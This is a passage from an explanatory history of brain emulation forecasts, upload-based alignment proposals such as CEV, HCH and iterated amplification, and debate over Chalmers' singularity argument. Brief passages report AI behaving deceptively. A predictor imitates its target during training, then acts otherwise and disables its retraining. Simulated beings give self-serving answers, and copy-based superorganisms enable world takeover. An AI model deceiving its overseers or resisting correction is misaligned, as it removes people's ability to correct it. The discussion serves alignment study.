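| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
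| 9 | Where the complexes sit in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The level 5 estimate, for example, is based on dividing the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments. Each compartment takes 1,000 operations per step and runs 10,000 steps a second, so the total is 10²² operations a second.

In an informal poll, most participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that at least the first emulations would need parts of levels 8 or 9. The participants agreed that levels 4 to 6 would require a scan that could resolve blocks of tissue 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The computing power required differs by a factor of ten million between levels 4 and 6.

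Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. Their supercomputer dates seem to assume the best computer in the world at any price. The report lists a price of $1 million for these dates, but the first entry refers to Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, and they put the cost of that much computing at about $100 million. Their conclusion still holds without the supercomputer dates, but only for a rich project. Spending $1 billion on ordinary computers would bring level 5 forward by nineteen years, from 2068 to about 2049.

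### Sandberg's 2014 forecast

The Roadmap gave dates only for computing. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) added scanning and neuroscience. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to show how the results vary. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios.

- **Level of detail.** The draws centred on detailed electrophysiology, roughly level 5, and typically varied by one level.
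- **Budget.** The project could spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing.
- **Computing power.** Price and performance followed a curve fitted to past data, which eventually levelled off.
- **Scanning.** Serious work began at some point in the next 30 years and took about ten years, give or take ten.
- **Neuroscience.** Turning scans into working models started at the same time, with a much wider spread of 30 years.

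In Sandberg's model, emulation arrives when the last of the three technologies does. He then reran the model with older computing data, and again with a curve that never levels off.

| Assumption about computing | Runs that never get enough power | Earliest quarter arrive by | Half arrive by | Three quarters arrive by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| Older data | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
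| No levelling off | None | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

The dates cover only the runs that produce an emulation. In the second row, which gives the 2059 date, more than half of the runs never do. The third row gives the latest dates even though it puts no limit on computing. Sandberg explained that a pure exponential follows the slower long-run trend and misses the acceleration after 2000. The choice of curve moves the median by about fifty years. Sandberg warned readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt" because his own guesses went into them.

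The model is more useful for thinking about which technology arrives last. In the main version, computing was last in 56% of successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If computing comes last, researchers will emulate mice and monkeys first and the public will have years of warning. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, and existing computers might immediately be able to run huge numbers of emulations.

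### How the dates have held up

Computing has kept fairly close to the Roadmap's schedule. In 2022, Frontier in Tennessee became the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ operations a second in the standard test, three years after the Roadmap's date for level 4.

Biology has advanced more slowly. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation straight away. Biologists mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but as of December 2026 nobody has faithfully emulated even that worm. The Roadmap projected that a supercomputer able to run a mouse brain at level 5 would exist around 2022, but there is still no complete map of a mouse brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a Wellcome Trust estimate that making one could take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the automated tracing would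 add $7–21 billion.

It is too early to test Sandberg's forecast, since it gave only a 2.4% chance of emulation before 2040. But the record so far looks more like the scenarios in which neuroscience or scanning, rather than computing, is the last to be ready. Emulation would arrive with less warning in those scenarios.

### The case for emulations before AI

In an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer way to reach general AI. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute reported the poll in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, an abstract for a 2011 conference, and developed the argument with her colleague Carl Shulman. The participants had chosen to attend a Singularity Summit, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts in general believed.

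Their first reason was that an emulation would be a fairly familiar sort of mind. A copied person already has human values, which a designer of AI has to specify from nothing. Long before the technology existed, psychologists could select candidates and others could design institutions to keep the copies honest. Much of that preparation for an unfamiliar AI would have to wait until someone had built it.

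The second reason was speed. In a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon imagined an arms race in which one side is four years ahead, as she said the United States was with the atomic bomb. If that side had emulations that ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand years to think about safety. Computers would also seem a thousand times slower to the emulations, who would therefore have less to gain from brute force and more from understanding what they were building, and could monitor their experiments more easily.

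The four thousand years depend on the rival side not stealing a copy or catching up, and on a mind staying sane and loyal for that long. Hanson had suggested in 1994 that emulations might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or thousand subjective years. Starting again from a saved copy would help, though the new copy would have to read its predecessors' notes. Salamon did not treat human values as a guarantee. She showed her audience a picture of marching soldiers when she reached that point, and concluded only that the strategy was "at least worth investigating".

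### Copies as slaves and as armies

Features that make emulations useful for research also make them easy to abuse. Hanson warned in a 1994 essay that if pirates took one copy of a person, millions of copies might end up "tortured into working as slaves". In *The Age of Em*, he doubted that pain would often be worth using, since modern employers almost never use it. Caplan answered that modern workers can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and fear of execution seems to have motivated them well enough. If Caplan is right, an owner could force copies to do safety research or anything else.

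Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered copies who would cooperate willingly. He called a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if each was ready to let itself be deleted for the group's sake. Such a group could save one member when it was at its best on a good morning, then run a fresh copy from that state for each short task and delete it afterwards. It could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep the best student. Emulations who feared deletion would refuse to work like this, and once wages fell close to running costs, even a modest advantage would let the superorganism price them out of work.

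Shulman thought that there were already people whose emulations would accept deletion. In a recent survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives having their body destroyed and an identical one built elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

A superorganism could also staff an army or a police force with copies of one tested individual and replace them before their loyalties changed. It might be more willing to start a war, because it could restore its dead from storage once it had new hardware. Ordinary people would see retaliation that killed 90% of a country's inhabitants as a catastrophe. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would make it easier for one power to take control of the world, including a power with terrible values.

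Shulman thought the same ability could also help rival governments keep treaties that would otherwise collapse. They could form inspection teams from trusted copies on each side, then return the inspectors to a saved state so that they carried no secrets home. Governments could then restrain competition that might gradually strip emulated minds of happiness, humour and even consciousness. He advised choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully, because their values might last. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He read the paper as further support for the Singularity Institute's belief that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world, which he had disputed in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

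### Would the research produce brain-like AI first?

Even someone who accepted the whole case for emulations might have a reason not to fund the research, because neuroscientists might learn enough about the brain's learning rules to build an AI that used them long before they could copy a particular person. Such an AI would have some of the brain's abilities without anyone's values. The Roadmap had mentioned the possibility as a benefit, noting that a simulation of cortical circuits might serve as a general learning system.

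The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop on such questions after its 2011 Summit. A LessWrong discussion, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, quotes the resulting report. The participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI designed from scratch came first, but they still concluded that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. Their most important tiebreaker was that accelerating it would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. According to the report, its method of collecting opinions had many shortcomings.

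In the discussion, one reader doubted that brain-like AI would come first, arguing that an engineer can't learn how to build a mind from knowing how neurons work, any more than from knowing how transistors work. Another answered that evolution had already shaped neurons for intelligence and that the brain shows how to connect them. The computational neuroscientist Randal Koene, who had attended the Oxford workshop, later discussed the problem with Sandberg. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, they concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much, since it need not depend on understanding the brain's algorithms. That fits the Roadmap's idea of copying without understanding, but the Roadmap also says that nobody could do this in practice without some understanding of function, so there is still a risk that emulation research would help AI.

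In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because computers would then be slower and its effects more gradual. Hanson had made a similar argument twenty years earlier. Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

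Eckersley and Sandberg's conclusion is compatible with the workshop's, because they asked how dangerous emulation itself would be, while the workshop participants also considered how emulation research might affect AI. Early emulations could cause a gentler economic shock and still hasten a worse danger from AI.

Eckersley and Sandberg thought the safety of brain emulation, and of publishing research on it, depended heavily on computer security. If owners can protect their machines, emulations are safe on them, and open research lets many groups share the technology. If processing time is easy to steal, an attacker can run copies of an emulation on as many computers as it can find, and publishing the methods may make things worse. They leaned towards thinking that security was achievable, and tentatively recommended open research.

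### Bostrom's assessment in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom weighed these arguments together in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary, lists emulation among the book's five routes to superintelligence, alongside AI, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations.

He examined three supposed advantages of emulation: people would understand emulations better than AI, emulations would have human motives, and the takeoff would be slower. He saw some merit in each but was cautious about all three. The first emulations might be crude, distorted versions of a person. Even a perfect copy would have human failings, and people have often behaved badly when they gained power. The book discusses adjusting emulations' motives with the digital equivalent of drugs, and organising them into institutions where some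 monitor others.

Bostrom also pointed out that emulations would not remove the need to deal with AI. They would probably go on to build it, perhaps very soon in calendar time, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. If the AI transition carried a 30% risk of disaster without emulations, and the arrival of emulations carried a 15% risk of its own, emulations would have to cut the AI risk to below about 18% to reduce the total risk.

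Bostrom judged that having emulations first would probably make the AI transition itself safer, but that nobody could say whether it would lower the total risk. He found funding the research even harder to justify, because it might lead to brain-like AI, which he considered more dangerous than either emulation or AI designed from scratch. He thought the strategy would appeal mainly to people who were very pessimistic about humans controlling AI, had little fear of brain-like AI or a second transition, and expected the two technologies to arrive close enough together that a deliberate effort could change which came first. Like Vinge in 1993, he found it more attractive to make biological humans more capable first.

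## Imagined uploads in proposals for aligning AI, 2004 to the present

People who argued for developing emulations before AI wanted the emulations to be built. But a simulated person can also help define an AI's goal without ever existing, because the AI only has to estimate what that person would choose.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a Friendly AI should start by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He illustrated the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his words without getting him the diamond. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

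Extrapolation can also change Fred's character. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, the AI should not count it among the things Fred wants.

To find this out, the AI would model each person's mind in as much detail as it needed. It would estimate what the person would think after learning new facts, thinking for a year, or growing up for another fifty years. One could do these things to an upload, though the proposal doesn't ask anyone to become one. Yudkowsky wrote that he began thinking along these lines when he read *Diaspora*, Greg Egan's novel about minds that live in computers, but he did not say what in the book had prompted him.

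He used three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation.

- **Spread** is unpredictability. A person's future wish may depend on chance or on decisions they have not yet made.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. At a short distance they would readily agree, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

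Wishes are "coherent" when many extrapolated people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Within two days he had doubts about building these rules in from the start, because they might make it too hard to adopt better ones. He meant the scheme only as a first procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace.

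### The objections Yudkowsky listed

People's wishes might not cohere at all. Yudkowsky expected some agreement, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, and because hatreds cancel out while general goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, did not. Still, two people could agree on every fact and disagree about how much liberty matters. Yudkowsky accepted this, and thought that if humanity wanted nothing coherent, the AI should stop safely instead of forcing an answer.

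People's extrapolated wishes might also cohere around something terrible. If 80% of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might exclude the other 20%, or let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility". He decided against building in a bill of rights to prevent it, partly because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong, and partly because he wouldn't want programmers from al-Qaeda to do the same with theirs.

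He suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. But an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have vetoed interracial marriage, so a judge could also block moral progress.

Another objection comes from uploading. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person, in which case the AI would create billions of people just to find out what people want. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might not need such detail. It could be 99% confident that 78% to 82% of humanity would agree on something without knowing exactly what any individual would think. He worried, however, that avoiding conscious simulations might bias the result, and told readers to ask him again in a year.

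The problem is still open. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that AI developers need to avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration.

### Christiano's indirect normativity

Yudkowsky had described what he wanted without saying how to write it down for a machine. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later worked at OpenAI, tried to be more exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He took the term "indirect normativity" from Bostrom, who used it to mean giving an AI a way to find out what is good instead of a list of good things.

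*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, sets out the proposal in two steps.

1. Specify a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good.

The AI's goal is whatever utility function (a rule that scores possible outcomes) the simulated person ends up with. The post compares this to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which specifies exactly one number even though nobody could ever count that far.

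One early reader thought using uploads to solve the problem was like founding a city on the moon to work on global warming. Others replied that nobody would have to run the simulation, because the AI could reason about what the simulation would probably produce. Someone who knows the uploaded person well can already be sure that person would not decide to kill everyone. But an AI might still seize enormous amounts of computing power to get a more exact answer.

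Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution, but he thought it was the first precise goal to be "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to disaster if an AI pursued it without restrictions. Even that depends on who is modeled and how faithfully. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. A programmer might leave hunger out of the model because hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, but experience of hunger may also be part of why people care about others who suffer. This seemingly technical decision could therefore change the ethical result, especially after centuries of simulated thought. The post argues that Yudkowsky's version is better because it consults everyone.

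Christiano used the same approach for other hard questions. In *Indirect decision theory*, he considered having an AI rely on the judgement he would reach after idealised reflection, so that people would not first have to settle how a rational agent should choose. He left open whether this would work as well as having the AI maximise the value of outcomes directly.

### Humans consulting HCH

In 2016 Christiano replaced the one person who thinks for centuries with many copies who each think briefly. His post *Humans consulting HCH* describes a man called Hugh who can put questions to a machine, which answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. "HCH" stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano called HCH the best way he then had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment".

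Suppose a town asks Hugh what to do about flooding over the next fifty years. He passes two smaller questions to copies A and B, who divide them again.

| Who answers | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh | Should the town build a flood wall or move the 200 houses by the river? | Build the wall, which is $4 million better |
| Copy A | How much would the wall save, after costs? | 90% of $60 million, minus $30 million, is $24 million |
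| Copy A1 | How much damage would floods do without a wall? | Two floods at $30 million each would do $60 million |
| Copy A2 | What share of the damage would the wall prevent? | 90% |
| Copy A3 | What would the wall cost? | $20 million to build and $200,000 a year to maintain, or $30 million |
| Copy B | How much would moving the houses save, after costs? | $60 million minus $40 million is $20 million |
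| Copy B1 | How much damage would moving them prevent? | All $60 million |
| Copy B2 | What would moving them cost? | $200,000 a house, or $40 million |

Only Hugh has to consider the whole problem, and he sees just two summaries. The bottom copies could divide their questions further, so a deep enough tree might handle problems far too large for one person. No copy runs long enough to go mad or forget what it cared about, which people had worried might happen to emulations that lived for centuries.

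The definition is circular, and more than one machine might satisfy it. For instance, if Hugh always repeated the machine's answer, any answer would fit. A commenter on the post described a version that avoids this by starting with a prediction of Hugh working alone and adding one level at a time. Reaching the full, infinite version would take infinitely many rounds of training.

### Iterated amplification

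A tree in which everyone has ten assistants, going ten levels down, would need about eleven billion copies of Hugh. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a training method that can approximate such a tree with a trained model in place of the copies.

1. Hugh answers simple questions, like those given to A1 or B2, and a model learns to imitate him.
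2. Hugh takes on harder questions, like those given to A and B. He divides them up, and copies of the model answer the parts.
3. A new model learns to give the combined answers directly, without the intermediate steps.
4. Hugh uses the new model to answer still harder questions, and the process repeats.

Each round adds roughly one level to the tree. The researchers wanted to train AI on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Their method needs no separate reward for success, and in tests on algorithmic problems the AI learned complex behaviour efficiently. Many such problems divide neatly. For example, to find where a card ends up after 64 identical shuffles, one can work out the effect of 32 shuffles and apply it twice. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the training method than for the idea that questions about ethics or politics can be divided in this way.

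By this stage, not much remained of the upload.

| Proposal | What it keeps from uploading | What replaces the brain scan |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Improved versions of everyone alive | Whatever model of people the AI can build |
| Indirect normativity | One simulated person with centuries to think | A mathematical definition that nobody has to run |
| HCH | Unlimited copies of one person | Imagined copies, or a model's predictions of them |
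| Iterated amplification | A person who delegates to helpers that imitate them | A trained model and a living person |

### Mistakes, indivisible tasks and hostile minds

In the flood example, a mistake by copy A2 could make the final answer wrong. If the wall would actually prevent 80% of the damage instead of 90%, it would save only $18 million after costs, and the town should move the houses. Larger trees create more chances for such mistakes. If each copy is right 99% of the time and every answer matters, a tree of eight people gets everything right about 92% of the time. A tree with ten assistants per person and three levels below Hugh contains 1,111 people and would get everything right about once in 70,000 tries.

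Hugh could reduce the errors by having three copies answer each question and taking the majority answer. If their mistakes were independent, the larger tree would then get everything right about 72% of the time. But copies of one person tend to share blind spots, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that all three make, such as forgetting about maintenance.

Some tasks may be impossible to divide into short questions. A scientist may need to hold a whole hypothesis in mind to notice what is wrong with it, and a series of short answers may not be able to replace that. Supporters of HCH have suggested that 2¹⁰⁰ copies of a business owner might together draft a contract at least as well as a business owner who was already an expert. Critics see no reason to expect even an enormous number of short periods of thought to achieve what one long period can. Yudkowsky could stipulate that extrapolated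 people had thought for a long time, but supporters of HCH have to show that the tree of copies gives the same result as long thought.

Copies also know only what Hugh knows, so if he has never learned how often the river floods, more copies will not help. Christiano's supporters accept this, but reply that the tree should work out how to learn from new evidence.

Another objection is that the simulation might contain someone other than the person it was meant to copy. Christiano (2011) raised this concern in *Hazards for formal specifications*, before he published his own proposal. A programmer might define Hugh's brain as the simplest program that matches recordings of it, but that program might be a simulated world with intelligent beings in it. If those beings guessed what their world was for, they could reproduce the recordings and then give answers that served their own ends. Nobody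 knows how likely this is, and it matters most for definitions that involve searching through every possible program.

Trained models raise a more practical version of the problem. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 LessWrong post, discusses Yudkowsky's argument that a system able to predict a person very well may have to be smarter than that person, just as an actress is more than the character she plays. Such a system might imitate Hugh throughout training and do something else later. Retraining it whenever its circumstances change would catch ordinary errors, but could fail if its first serious error was to disable the retraining.

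### What survives in recent work

Some later designs still define an AI's goal through simulated people. *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* describes one that starts from models of human brains and works out what values their owners would hold if they were more rational. In practice, it would have to use approximations in place of complete brain data. A questioner preferred Christiano's 2012 design because it assumed less about the nature of ethics. They also doubted that people's basic norms settle their moral views, since those views depend heavily on the people they associate with.

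*Alignment as uploading with more steps* stays closest to the original idea. It claims that a faster copy of a person would usually care about the original, and suggests that copying may be the only way to get a smarter agent that is really on someone's side. Nobody can yet scan a brain in enough detail to copy it, so the paper proposes training a model from scratch to predict one person's actions. The model would first get current recordings of the person's brain, which make prediction easy. It would then get older and older ones, so that it had to learn how the person thinks instead of reading off a decision already made.

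According to the post, a model like this would probably be less capable than commercial AI with the same computing power. The opening claim also depends a good deal on the person. The evidence for it is mostly the writer's confidence that they would treat their own copy well, and Hanson and Shulman had described many reasons why others might not.

Most recent papers that discuss coherent extrapolated volition adopt less of the idea. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats it as the purest form of the view that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover, and does not find that view very useful. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts it as a precursor but does not assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint. It aims to help many different people and institutions pursue their own goals now.

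*Position* (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky that AI should serve something better than people's present behaviour. But it would require accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules even if an idealised humanity wanted otherwise. If that humanity approved of deceiving people out of kindness, an AI that followed its volition would do so, which the paper rules out. Yudkowsky had refused to fix such requirements in advance because programmers might choose the wrong ones. The paper answers that almost any set of goals depends on these four, and that people can already test an AI for accuracy and competence, whereas nobody can check what an idealised humanity would want.

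The link between uploading and the methods AI companies now use is only an analogy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes the industry's main plan as one in which each generation of automated AI researchers would help train a slightly more capable one. This resembles iterated amplification, because people would rely on each generation to help oversee the next, but the automated researchers are not copies of anybody. In HCH, the reason to trust the answers is that they all come from Hugh. A company that trains its models on millions of people's writing and then rewards them for good results needs a different reason to trust them.

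## How philosophers judged the singularity and uploading, 2010 to the present

An AI can predict what a simulated Hugh would say whether or not the simulation would feel anything, but people who hope to upload themselves have to care whether it would. Philosophers had argued about consciousness and personal identity for centuries, but few had applied those arguments to uploading or examined the intelligence explosion before the Australian philosopher David Chalmers did both. After speaking at the 2009 Singularity Summit, he published *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), which set out the case for an intelligence explosion as a series of numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

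### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step of his argument, set out below, holds only if no "defeater" prevents it.

1. People will build AI before long.
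2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, a far more cautious timeline than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or machine, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would count, but a natural ceiling on intelligence would not, because then the ability would never have existed. Without this restriction the conclusion would be almost empty, since it would mean only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

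To support the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would behave roughly as a person does. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some critics, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, hold that no ordinary computer can do what a brain does. Chalmers answered that an AI need not be an ordinary computer, and that if brains use a special quantum process, engineers could build machines that use it too.

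The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if improving it yields more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. A learning algorithm probably is extendible. So if emulations came first, people would still need another method to reach AI+, though Chalmers expected fast emulations to help find one.

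In 2010, David Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but he thought it somewhat more likely than not by 2100. He wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Machine learning was one of the four routes to human-level AI he listed, and it has since advanced so quickly that his forecast now looks slow.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good had left this step unstated. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its human designers. It can then design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so can each of its successors. If superintelligence means a hundred times the human level, the machines would reach it within 49 generations, because 1.1⁴⁹ is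 about 107.

Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, so Chalmers gave a version of his argument that doesn't assume it is. This version requires an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where a better programmer can write a program that programs better still. Improving this ability must also improve others. Chalmers thought skill at science might well grow along with skill at programming, but he was less confident about wisdom or happiness.

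### What could stop it

Chalmers sorted the ways the argument could fail.

- **Structural obstacles.** Humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or each improvement may be smaller than the last.
- **Correlation obstacles.** Machines may improve enormously at programming without improving much at anything else people care about.
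- **Situational defeaters.** A war, an accident or a shortage of energy or money may stop the work.
- **Motivational defeaters.** People may not want to build AI+, or governments may prevent it. An AI+ may also decline to build its own successor, either because its designers made it reluctant or because it sees that a successor would not serve its interests.

Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely, though he did not think any obstacle was certain to work. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States would not block AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that governments would reason this way. If Chalmers was right about the most likely obstacle, an intelligence explosion depends a good deal on what people decide to do.

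### The replies in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*

The journal invited responses and printed them in 2012. In his reply, *The singularity* (2012), Chalmers thanks Bostrom, Kurzweil, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others for 26 contributions. He did not change his thesis that there will be superintelligence within centuries unless certain specific conditions prevent it.

Several contributors doubted that the idea of general intelligence was clear or that it applied to machines. The philosopher David Thorstad, who later raised objections of his own, lists Jesse Prinz, Chris Nunn and Francis Heylighen among them. Their complaint is reasonable as a criticism of how people talk about the singularity, but it barely weakens the version of the argument that relies on programming, because a machine can be very good at building machines even if nobody agrees on what intelligence is.

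Others, including Arkady Plotnitsky and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, doubted that machines would reach human-level intelligence. Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, complained that AI researchers kept mistaking a successful first step for progress towards the goal. Progress since 2012 has considerably weakened the doubt about human-level AI, but Dreyfus's complaint still has some force against anyone who assumes that a trend must continue.

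Two of the replies were about living with an AI+. Shanahan (2012), who worked on robotics and cognition, started from Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it, because understanding depends on a shared way of life. An AI+ could be even harder to understand than the lion. That would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but it would make the results harder to check. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote about how to keep an AI confined, which Vinge had thought hopeless. Greenfield (2012), in *The singularity*, offered what she called "reality checks" from neuroscience.

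### Do diminishing returns defeat the argument?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, granted that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputed the growth that is supposed to follow. He defined the singularity hypothesis as the prediction of a long period of accelerating growth in machine intelligence that ends with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

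Thorstad first argues that the singularity hypothesis starts out improbable and needs very good evidence. Many quantities grow explosively for a while and then stop. For example, a well-known 1960 model fitted to past growth projected that world population would become infinite in 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

Thorstad found that Chalmers had given very little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. But this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent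 than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis little more than a plausible guess.

Thorstad also had evidence against it. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort as at the start. New drugs and better crop yields also take more research than they used to. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, so even a better angler is left with the harder ones.

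How fast the gains shrink determines whether this defeats the argument or only slows progress. The table shows three patterns of improvement for the successors of a first machine with a capability of 1.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | 1.56 | No limit, but doubling takes about 620 generations |
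| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… (half as much each time) | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never passes 1.22 |

Chalmers himself used the halving pattern as his example of diminishing returns, and that pattern would defeat his third premise. The middle pattern never stops, but its progress becomes negligible.

The chip industry's record is much less severe than either. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so an eighteenfold rise in effort works out at roughly 14% more for each doubling. If the industry had never hired another researcher, a thousandfold improvement would have taken about 39 years instead of 20. If machines did the research, the doublings would speed up as long as each one let the machines do more than 14% more research than before, and slow down if the gain were smaller. Whether progress speeds up therefore depends on how much extra research each improvement makes possible, as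 well as on diminishing returns.

Thorstad argues that even exponential growth in processing power would add little intelligence. Computers' processing power has grown exponentially, but their performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting has improved only linearly. Transistor counts rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Linear improvement is hard to interpret, though. Chess ratings, for example, use a scale on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers had noticed the underlying problem, which is that for any measure of intelligence on which his own argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. In practice, what matters is how much faster the machines do AI research,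 and chess ratings are weak evidence of that.

Thorstad also argues that one bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Improving AI also takes mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight. He is surely right that this couldn't happen overnight, but his algorithm example supports a weaker conclusion than a halt, because research that went ten times faster would fit a century of progress into a decade.

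Physical limits are harder to overcome, because transistors are now only about ten atoms wide and chips overheat if they draw too much power. But these limits apply to particular technologies, and nobody knows how intelligent a machine could be within them. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the maximum possible intelligence.

Bostrom's eighteen-month model fares worst. In *Superintelligence*, the speed of improvement equals the effort divided by the difficulty of making further progress. If effort grows with the machine's intelligence and difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. To get infinite intelligence in a finite time, Bostrom supposed that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He justified this with Moore's law, assuming that research effort had stayed roughly constant, when it had risen eighteenfold.

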